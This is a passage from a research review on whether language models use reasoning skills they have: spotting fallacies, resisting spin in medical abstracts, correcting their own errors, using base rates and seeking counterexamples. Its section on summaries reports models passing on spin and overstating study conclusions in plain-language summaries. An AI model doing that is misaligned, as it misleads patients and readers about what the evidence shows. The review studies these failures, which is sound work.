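Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) offer an explanation in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. Most fallacies resemble a legitimate pattern of argument. For example, a fallacious appeal to authority that cites a talk-show host on the climate follows the same pattern as a sound argument that cites a climatologist. Standard tests contain hardly any of the sound versions, so a model can do well by recognising the pattern without judging whether the argument uses it properly.

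To separate the two abilities, the researchers had a model write sound arguments that follow the same pattern as a fallacy, and equally careful arguments on the same topics that follow a different pattern. Three human annotators checked a sample of the arguments that share the fallacy's pattern and judged 93% of them valid.

The researchers then gave the arguments to Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B, without a chain of thought. Sonnet 5 flagged 37.6% of the sound arguments with the matching pattern as fallacies, and Haiku 4.5 flagged 66.6%. Sonnet 5 named the matching fallacy 31 percentage points more often for these arguments than for arguments with a different pattern. The overall rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of the ordinary sound arguments from an existing test, a smaller share than of the new ones. When the researchers asked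 only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it was, Sonnet 5 flagged a larger share of the ordinary arguments than of the new ones.

A model judge therefore probably overstates how many fallacies other models write. Comparing two prompts removes some of this bias, because the same judge reads both sets of arguments, but some remains. A model that has just read a warning may avoid citing experts altogether, and the judge would then report fewer fallacies even if the experts had been good ones. The result also weakens the claim that models can name fallacies. Similarly, a model that defines a concept correctly may not be able to apply it.

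### Spin in medical summaries

Testing recognition and writing in the same model is more informative. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In one example, a trial of two breast cancer treatments found no significant difference in how soon the disease progressed. The abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other, with results slightly in its favour. A version without spin concluded that treatment A was not more effective.

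Researchers gave 22 models 30 cancer-trial abstracts with spin and 30 matching versions without it. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. The researchers separately asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In an earlier study, human experts had rated treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference was larger for every model, including those that were good at detecting spin.

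The models also rewrote each abstract in plain language for a fifth-grader. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries. Their ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had contained spin. The raters were susceptible to spin, so the size of this difference isn't reliable. But they saw only the summaries, so some of the spin must have remained in them. The difference was similar whichever model had written the summary, so even Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have passed on spin that it could detect almost perfectly when asked.

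Yun and colleagues also found that prompts can reduce the effect, which again suggests that models have the skill but don't use it unprompted. Repeating a paper's exaggerated conclusion would be defensible if the summary attributed it to the paper. But a patient who reads that a treatment works slightly better can't tell that the numbers don't support it.

A general instruction to be accurate may not stop a model from overgeneralizing. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most models stated broader conclusions than the originals did. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The instruction may have been too vague to direct the models to the limits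 of each study.

These summarising experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Singh and colleagues tested newer models, but only on recognising fallacies, not on writing arguments. It is therefore still unknown how often the models of late 2026 write fallacies they could recognise.

### The same error in two places

Models might also fail to correct an error once it is in their own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's answer. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer is 3. If the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model points out the mistake. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3". The model can go on to correct the error, but it often stops there.

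Tsui calls the relative loss the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own answer, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. A model that corrects an error in one place evidently has the skill to correct the same error in the other.

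Across 14 open models that don't reason at length, the average blind spot was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4% over all three sets of problems. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
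| Simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although the word gives no information about what is wrong or how to fix it. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Lack of skill can't explain most of the errors the models left in their answers, since adding one word led the models to correct many of them. But every problem in the test contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

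Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own answers, while two of the Qwen3 models corrected 0.4%.

Comparing errors in a user's message with errors in the model's own answer isn't entirely fair to the models. A user who presents a question with a wrong answer seems to want it checked, so the message may prompt the model to do so. When the wrong answer is the model's own, it already looks finished, so stopping is the natural next step. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

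The effect was also far smaller for errors that models had actually made. Tsui collected mistakes by three small models and showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had missed all of these errors the first time, even though they were able to correct at least that share. They may have been unable to correct the rest, whether the errors appeared in their own output or in a user's message. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of its ordinary mistakes a model could fix if it checked its work.

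### What the training data contain

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers, so a model rarely sees an answer that begins with a mistake and then corrects it. To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "However" in several public datasets. In five datasets of ordinary answers, the median example contained none. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

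Such words are a crude measure, because "However" has many uses besides correcting a mistake. A training experiment provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of text by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On school word problems, the model went from correcting 1.9% of the errors in its own answers to correcting 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned to check its work rather than learned more mathematics. But the training also reduced the share of errors it corrected in the user's message, from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems.

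Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two small models. Tsui measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's own answer, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's error. With a moderate shift, the small Llama model corrected 25.8% of the errors in its own answers to school word problems, up from 1.9%. A random shift of the same size had no effect in that test. So the model's internal record of whose turn it is influences whether it corrects an error. "Wait" hardly changed the activity in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

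Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own answer. Many began their continuation with "Wait" unprompted. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, rose from 56.7% to 90.2% when Tsui added the word. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.8% without it.

The order was reversed on questions with faulty premises, where DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. A model can evidently learn to check its own work without learning to tell users about their mistakes. One plausible reason is that checking helps the model reach the right answer, while reporting a flaw in the question usually doesn't.

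### Does a fresh session help?

A model that reasons at length may correct an error partway through an answer but may still miss errors in a finished document. If models correct errors more readily in someone else's text, one remedy would be to show them their own work as if it were new. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had written 30 computer programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song then planted five errors in each. One error made a program for counting business days treat Saturday as a working day.

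Opus 4.6 reviewed each text under four conditions. The table shows the share of planted errors it found and the share of its reports that matched a planted error. The F1 score combines the two.

| What the reviewer saw | Errors found | Reports that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
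| The whole conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same conversation, but not significantly better than reviewing there once. The first version of the paper had reported a significant advantage over the single review, but it disappeared when Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records could not be verified. The reviews also differed in language, with Korean used in the original conversation and English in the fresh sessions. The experiment therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it does not support skipping the first.

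None of the reviews found many of the errors. Song explicitly asked for a review, yet even under the best conditions Opus 4.6 missed about seven in ten of the planted errors. The automatic scoring may explain some of the misses, since it had to match each report to a planted error by location and wording. But if the scores are roughly right, reminding a model to check its work still leaves most errors undetected.

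### Doubts about the skill itself

Earlier researchers had questioned whether models can judge reasoning well enough to correct themselves. In the 2023 test by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4 had the highest accuracy, 87.7%, and most other models stayed below 80%. The models had particular trouble with errors of logical form, such as concluding that someone without outer ears cannot hear because people with outer ears can. Even GPT-4's accuracy is low for checking a long argument. If it judged each step independently with that accuracy, it would judge all ten steps of a ten-step argument correctly only about 27% of the time.

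Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, staged debates in which GPT-3.5 tried to persuade another model of a claim. GPT-4 accepted the claim in 67% of debates when the persuader had help writing fallacious arguments, and in 37% when it didn't. In some debates between two copies of GPT-3.5, one copy used a fallacy on purpose and the other accepted it. Being able to produce a fallacy on request evidently didn't enable the model to spot one unprompted. But the debates measured persuasion, and the second model might have recognised the fallacies if it had been asked to identify them.

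The models in both of these studies are three years old, so their failures are weak evidence of how skilled current models are. As with Norris's students, we can tell whether a model that makes an error knew it was an error only by testing recognition separately. There is little doubt that models can recognise simple errors, since the 14 models in Self-Correction Bench corrected 91% of them when they appeared in a user's message. Their ability to recognise a weak generalisation in an essay or a subtle bug in a long program still has to be measured.

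## Do models use base rates when nothing in the task mentions them?

In 2023 and 2024, some language models could solve textbook base-rate problems, though not reliably. These problems state the base rate and ask for a probability, so they mainly test whether a model can do the calculation. In ordinary requests, the user rarely supplies a base rate, and the model has to recognise that it needs one.

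### The taxi problem

In the best-known textbook problem about base rates, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was blue?

The tempting answer is 80%, which ignores how rare blue cabs are. Bayes' rule takes both facts into account:

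P(blue | witness says blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 41%

Counting cabs gives the same result. If the witness saw 100 cabs in these proportions, they would identify 12 of the 15 blue ones correctly and mistake 17 of the 85 green ones for blue. Only 12 of their 29 reports of a blue cab would be right, so the cab was probably green, even though the witness is fairly reliable.

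The answer depends heavily on the base rate. With the same witness, the chance that the cab was blue is 17% if 5% of cabs are blue, and 80% if half are.

### The same accident without the numbers

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "A taxi hit my parked car last night and drove off. My neighbour saw it and says it was a Blue Cab. Please write to the company and demand that they pay for the repair." The logic is the same, but the request contains no percentages and no question about probability. A confident letter would do what the user asked. A model that applied the norm would also ask how many of the town's taxis belong to Blue Cab and how well the neighbour could see. It might word the letter as an enquiry and suggest looking for camera footage.

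The letter requires more of the model than the textbook problem does. The model has to notice that the neighbour's word may not settle the matter, and then ask for the missing number or look it up. It also has to decide which number is relevant, whereas the textbook problem supplies only one. Blue Cab might run 15% of the city's taxis but most of those that work on that street at night. A model could therefore answer 41% on the textbook problem every time and still write the confident letter.

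In other cases the model can recall the base rate. Suppose a user with no symptoms has tested positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and asks how to break the news to the family. If the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, 10,000 tests will produce about one true positive and 100 false ones, so the user's chance of having the disease is roughly 1%. A model may well know how rare the disease is, but the user's question about talking to the family doesn't mention it.

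The frequencies a model recalls can also be wrong. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training data are unlikely to reflect true base rates. For example, people who don't know the answer to a question online usually don't reply, so the data underrepresent how often people don't know. A dramatic disease could likewise appear in far more texts than its frequency warrants. The paper adds that a user's wording can artificially narrow the context in which a model answers. The request for a letter does this by treating Blue Cab's guilt as settled.

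### Puzzles that a model may recognise

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) describes tests with a classic problem that asks how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both used Bayes' rule and reached the correct answer. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave 10%, which the paper identifies as the incidence rate. In another test, however, both GPT models also answered 10% instead of the correct 7.7%. The paper concludes that numbers in a prompt lead models to use formulas, though not always correctly or consistently. If so, the numbers in a textbook problem work as a hint that is missing from the request for a letter.

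In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models 16 questions from the psychology of decision-making, 100 times each. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, and one of those tested base-rate neglect by asking for a probability. They classified each answer as rational, the typical human error, or neither.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten belief questions, including the one on base rates. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight questions, Llama 3 70B on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On the base-rate question, some of Claude 3 Opus's answers were neither rational nor the mistake people usually make. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the improvement from one generation to the next suggests that current models would do better on the same questions.

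However, the researchers used the psychologists' original questions. As with the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model may remember the answer, or recognise the type of problem and apply the usual formula. Changing the numbers in the taxi problem would rule out a memorised "41%", but a model could still recognise the puzzle from the witness, the two colours and the percentages. A new story would make the puzzle harder to recognise, but any version that includes a base rate and a request for a probability still shows most of what the model needs to do.

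An altered puzzle can also reveal the opposite mistake, using the formula where it doesn't apply. If the police in the taxi story later find the cab with the victim's paint on its bumper, the share of blue cabs in the city hardly matters, and a model that still answers 41% has recognised the puzzle without reasoning about the case.

The prompts that Bini and colleagues used gave a further hint. They asked the model whether its reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical, and described analytical reasoning as involving calculations. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory made their answers modestly more rational across the 16 questions. This small effect may understate models' unused skill with base rates, because the questions had already prompted them to calculate. Expected utility theory is also mainly about choosing between options,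 so it is only an indirect reminder to consult a base rate.

### Forecasts and business plans

Bini and colleagues also ran a forecasting task that comes closer to an unprompted test. The model sees a chart of 40 past values of some variable, learns only that they come from a "stable random process", and forecasts the next two. Each value depends on the one before it:

x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

Here μ is a constant, ε is random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly each value carries over into the next. A forecaster who overestimates ρ gives too much weight to the latest value and too little to the long-run average, which serves as the base rate. Suppose the average is 100 and the latest value is 140. If ρ is 0.5, the best forecast is 120, but a forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.8 will predict 132.

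GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made this mistake, as people do. The larger models of the same generation, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came close to the true ρ, so they gave roughly the right weight to a long-run average that nobody had told them to consider. They could see that average in the chart, though, whereas a user's request usually leaves out the base rate. The smaller models may have neglected the average or misread the chart.

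*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that resemble requests for business advice. In one, a company plans to launch a line of eco-friendly cleaning products, and the model estimates the chance of success as a percentage. A second version adds that another firm recently launched a similar line and gained 25% in market share. Neither version gives the success rate of such launches.

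The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on scenarios of this kind, covering 30 judgement biases, including base-rate neglect. Adding the information meant to trigger a bias moved the models' average estimates by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

These shifts are a poor measure of whether the models used base rates. Huang and colleagues treat the answer without the added information as the correct one. If most launches fail and a model gives a 70% chance of success in both versions, they count it as unbiased, even though it ignored the base rate both times. One firm's success with a similar product is also evidence, so a small rise in the estimate may be reasonable.

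Huang and colleagues also instructed models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes. Accuracy on the judgement tasks fell by an average of 4.4 points. By contrast, the instruction to check for faulty premises helped every model that Li and colleagues tested. The difference may be that the premise instruction specified what to look for, while "think carefully" doesn't tell a model to find out how often new products succeed. The scoring may also explain part of the drop, since any instruction that changes a model's estimates moves them away from the answers counted as correct.

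This is weak evidence about whether models use unstated base rates. Neither the forecasts nor the business scenarios show whether a model would ask for a missing base rate or recall one, as the letter to Blue Cab and the medical question require. The models tested are also at least two years old, so the results can't show how often models from late 2026 would do either.

### Doctors, nurses and pilots

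Using a base rate can also look like prejudice. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) studied this in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through five experiments with over 5,000 trials. They adapted the experiments from a 2019 study of people by Banaji and two colleagues.

In one experiment, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. After reading that one of them recently performed surgery, it estimates that chance again. It also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, so that the researchers can apply Bayes' rule to the model's own figures.

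Before the news about the surgery, the median estimated probability that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. Afterwards, the median estimated probability that the person who operated was the doctor was 95% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models reason in a roughly Bayesian way.

But this experiment hardly tests the use of base rates. Let p be the chance, before the news, that the person is the doctor, and let d and n be the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. Then

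P(doctor | surgery) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)n)

In more than 99% of trials the models put n at zero. The answer is then 100% whatever the base rate p is, so a model that ignored p would reach the same answer. The experiment also asks for p outright, so the task is prompted.

Another scenario, with a pilot and a flight attendant, is more informative. Claude's initial estimate of the probability that the man was the pilot averaged 93%, and GPT-4o's averaged 87%. The models were then told that one of the two, either the man or the woman, had talked to air traffic control. The table shows the average estimated probability that this person was the pilot.

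| Who answered | The man had talked to air traffic control | The woman had |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| People in the 2019 study | 89.7% | 67.8% |

Both models were a little less sure about the woman. Their own figures don't justify this difference, because they nearly always said that flight attendants never talk to air traffic control. On that assumption, the answer should have been 100% for both the man and the woman.

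Later in the same conversation, the models were told that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and were asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Both models answered "equally likely" in all 840 of their trials, and 79% of people gave that answer. The models and people then rated Person X's statement that the man was more likely to be a doctor, using a scale from 1 to 7 for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was. The median overall rating was 3.25 among people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude rated the statement 1 for both fairness and justice every time.

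In a separate experiment, the models had 30 imaginary cents to share with Person X. Claude always gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who said "equally likely". GPT-4o gave them about 14 and 15 cents respectively.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemn the kind of judgement they had just made. The charge is only partly fair. If nurses never operate, both people are certainly doctors, so Bayes' rule gives "equally likely" and Person X is wrong. The base rate matters only if nurses sometimes operate. Suppose doctors were 15 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery, and the chance of being a doctor, before taking the surgery into account, was 70% for the man and 30% for the woman. The chances would then be 97% for him and 87% for her.

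The low marks for accuracy therefore fit what the models had said about nurses in the hospital experiment. Their answers about the pilot are harder to defend, because they rated the woman's chance 4 to 6 points below the man's even on evidence they treated as conclusive, and then gave Person X very low marks for fairness.

Answers about other jobs were less consistent. In one question, a man and a woman had each poured concrete, and the models had to say who was more likely to be a construction worker. Amateurs pour concrete too, so it matters that most construction workers are men. Claude answered "equally likely" 99% of the time and GPT-4o 56% of the time. When the two had each put out a fire, GPT-4o always said they were equally likely to be firefighters, while Claude favoured the man more often than people did.

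### When leaving out a base rate is a choice

A model may answer "equally likely" about the two people pouring concrete because it overlooked the statistics, or because it was trained not to judge individuals by their sex. That norm is reasonable because mistakes based on group averages repeatedly affect the same people, those who are unusual for their group. Some of the averages also exist because employers used to turn women away.

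Whether to follow the norm depends on what the estimate is for. A hospital visitor who wants to know which of two people in scrubs is the doctor should read their badges, because the sex ratio is weak evidence and a wrong guess is insulting. But a doctor assessing whether a breast lump is cancer should consider the patient's sex, because breast cancer is far rarer in men and ignoring this would lead to worse care.

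Some tests reward models for ignoring group statistics. In one question, Huang and colleagues ask which of two speakers at an AIDS awareness event, a gay man or a lesbian, is HIV positive. The correct answer is that this can't be determined, and the three models chose that answer on 83% to 91% of ambiguous questions of this kind. It is correct even though HIV is much more common among gay men than among lesbians, because a difference in frequency can't establish whether a particular person has it. The frequencies would matter if the question were which speaker is more likely to have HIV, but a model that has learned to avoid stereotypes might still say that nobody can tell.

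Giving the model the same problem about taxi companies can help show whether it ignored the base rate by choice or by oversight. If it uses the share of blue cabs but not the share of men among construction workers, it can use base rates and is probably treating the two cases differently because one involves people. Its chain of thought may also mention the statistic and give a reason for setting it aside. In that case the model should tell the user, because someone who reads "equally likely" will take it as an estimate of the odds.

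## Do models try to disprove their own guesses?

In games where the player has to discover a hidden rule, most language models tested by early 2026 checked their guesses mainly with examples that fit them. Many of these models did better when the prompt told them how to look for counterexamples, and some newer reasoning models looked for them without being told.

### Wason's number game

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers (triples), and Wason told them whether each one fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

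One student guessed that the numbers go up in twos. She tested 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three fit, so she announced her rule and learned that it was wrong. More tests of this kind would not have helped, because every triple that goes up in twos is also increasing. She then announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, and later that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. The last two are the same rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes.

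Another student also began with triples that go up in twos, but then he tried 1, 2, 3. It fit, so the numbers did not have to go up in twos. He learned that 3, 2, 1 and 2, 2, 4 didn't fit, while 2, 4, 8 and 1, 9, 112 did. After ten minutes he announced the correct rule.

Only six students got the rule right the first time. Of the 22 who first announced a wrong rule, 15 had not tested a single triple that conflicted with their own ideas about it. Wason measured this with a ratio:

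I:C = (tests incompatible with the player's idea) / (tests compatible with it)

The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests averaged 1.79 for the six successful students. For the 22 others it averaged 0.24, or about one incompatible test for every four compatible ones.

Wason thought that looking for a counterexample was easy enough, but that most students lacked the readiness to do it. He linked this readiness to "a disposition to refute, rather than vindicate assertions".

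### When confirming tests make sense

Klayman and Ha objected in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that testing examples that fit a guess is often a good way to refute it. How a guess relates to the true rule determines which tests can refute it. The table shows three cases for a player who guesses "goes up in twos".

| True rule | The guess is | Triples that can refute it |
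|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | only those that don't fit the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | only those that fit the guess |
| Three even numbers | partly right | both kinds |

In the second case, 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but not the rule, so a player who only tries to confirm the guess will soon find out it is wrong. Wason chose a rule for which this couldn't happen.

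Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when the player doesn't know how it relates to the rule. Suppose the rule and the guess each cover a share p of all cases. The guess then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If z₊ is the chance that a case inside the guess refutes it, and z₋ is the chance that a case outside does, then

p × z₊ = (1 − p) × z₋, so z₊ = z₋ × (1 − p)/p

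If p is below one half, z₊ is larger than z₋. For example, suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory picks out 100 people, 40 of whom have it. Examining someone the theory picked out will refute it 60% of the time. Examining someone else will refute it only 0.6% of the time, because 60 of the other 9,900 people have the disease.

This reasoning assumes that the guess covers about as many cases as the rule. In Wason's game, the rule (increasing numbers) covers far more triples than the guess (numbers that go up in twos). The norm is therefore to choose the test most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not that test is incompatible with the guess. A low I:C ratio is a sign of poor reasoning only when the guess is likely to be too narrow.

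### The number game with language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) played the game with 11 models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran each with and without a chain of thought. Each starting triple fit four possible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each rule was the hidden rule in a separate game, for 80 games in all.

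In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fit. The scoring was generous, counting a game as solved if any guess was right. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with the guess it made before testing any triples.

Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without a chain of thought to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 11 models proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones.

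The researchers then tried two prompts based on studies of people:

- Think-in-Opposites asks the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. It also advises testing triples that contradict the current idea.
- Dual-Goal asks the model to discover two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. The DAX rule is the hidden rule, and MED triples are all those that break it.

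| | No added prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six models with a chain of thought | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Success, five models without | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Average I:C, six models with a chain of thought | .30 | .46 | .65 |
| Average I:C, five models without | .44 | .50 | .46 |

The paper reports that success rose from 42% to 56% on average, counting only the models with a chain of thought. The models without one gained a little from one prompt and lost a little from the other, and the changes in their I:C ratio could be due to chance. They had to reply in a single line, usually of about ten tokens, so they had little room to work out which feature to reverse.

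### More reasoning, fewer counterexamples

The models with a chain of thought solved more games, but not because they tested more counterexamples. Turning on the chain of thought in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its I:C ratio from .50 to .14. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. Longer reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the models learn more from each answer.

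A high ratio doesn't always reflect good strategy either. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-14B had a ratio of .72, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's .66. But it solved only 18 games, 14 of them with its opening guess, while Gemini solved 58. A model that replies in ten tokens may propose a triple that conflicts with its guess simply because it has lost track of the guess.

Within each group, however, higher ratios did go with higher success. The comparison includes the runs with the added prompts.

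### Blickets

Developmental psychologists devised another game to study how children learn about causes. The player puts objects on a machine and works out which ones are blickets, the objects that make it light up. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough to light the machine, while under an AND rule all the blickets have to be on it.

Suppose objects A and B together turn on the machine. Either one might be enough, or the machine might need both. A player who guesses that either is enough and keeps adding other objects will see the machine stay on every time, even if the guess is wrong. Removing A could refute the guess, because the machine would turn off if it needed both.

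GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* that models did worse with AND rules than with OR rules, whatever the prompting strategy. A program that always chose the most informative step solved both kinds of game perfectly, so the AND games weren't inherently harder. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, at times explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

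The researchers also gave the models a record of the informative program's tests, so they only had to draw the conclusion. All of them did better on AND games, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. The failure therefore comes partly from choosing poor tests and partly from drawing poor inferences from good ones.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 192 blicket games with nine of their models. Some games used a third rule, under which the machine needs exactly one blicket. Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of the five models with a chain of thought by about 9 percentage points on average. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 57% to 86%. The average for the other four models hardly changed.

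Training a model to reason at length didn't always help in these games. Llama 3.3 70B solved 78% of them with no added prompt, while a version that DeepSeek had trained to do so solved 41%. The I:C ratio was .82 for the original and .43 for DeepSeek's version. A model trained to reason longer may use the extra reasoning to support its first guess, though the paper doesn't examine this.

Stronger models do much better on a simple version of the game. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used four objects, two of which were blickets, and counted an answer as correct only if it got both the objects and the rule right. The adults in the table chose their own tests, as the models did.

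| Player | AND games solved | OR games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 had almost no trouble with AND rules, without being told to look for counterexamples. It was still less efficient than the best adults, averaging 10.4 tests in the AND games it solved, compared with their 8.5.

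### Newer models and guesses that are too narrow

Klayman and Ha's objection applies to some of the number games that Jhaveri and colleagues used. In one game, the starting triple is −1, −21, −81 and the hidden rule is that every number ends in 1. Suppose a model guesses "descending" and tests 9, 5, 2. This triple fits the guess but breaks the hidden rule, so the answer refutes the guess. Yet this useful test still counts as a sign of confirmation bias in the I:C ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, but several are not, including "all cube numbers".

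Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, made this criticism and designed a game that avoids the problem. The player sees three words, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to find the category they share. The words come from a narrow category (here vertebrates), but the answer is a broader one (animals), so the player's first guess is usually too narrow. To discover this, the player has to test something outside the guess, such as three insects. Using words also makes a model less likely to recognise Wason's puzzle.

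The researchers ran 100 games of up to 20 turns with 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75%, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and GLM-5 58%. The best model without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with long reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano solved only 12%.

Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 24% of the small GPT-OSS-20B's fit the model's current guess, compared with between 66% and 82% for the models without long reasoning. These newer reasoning models therefore tested mostly outside their guesses, which none of the 11 models did in the number game. But the games differ too much to compare directly. In the word game, the model had to give a hypothesis and a reason with every test, which may itself encourage it to think about what the test could show.

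Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini classify how each guess related to the answer. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests, so only a test that didn't fit the guess could refute it. Models that ran fewer confirming tests refuted their guesses far more often. About half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests refuted its current guess, compared with 18% of Llama 4 Maverick's.

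GPT-5.2-Chat still failed a quarter of the games, and confirming tests may not have been the main reason. In 92% of its failed games, at least one guess was about the words themselves, for example that they all start with the same letter. A model can readily reject its guesses and still fail because it doesn't generate the right one.

### Did the prompts remind the models or teach them?

Like the warning about fallacies, the prompts in the number game may have taught the models something as well as reminding them. Think-in-Opposites gives a procedure (find a feature, reverse it and test the result), so a model that did not know how to look for a counterexample could improve by following the steps.

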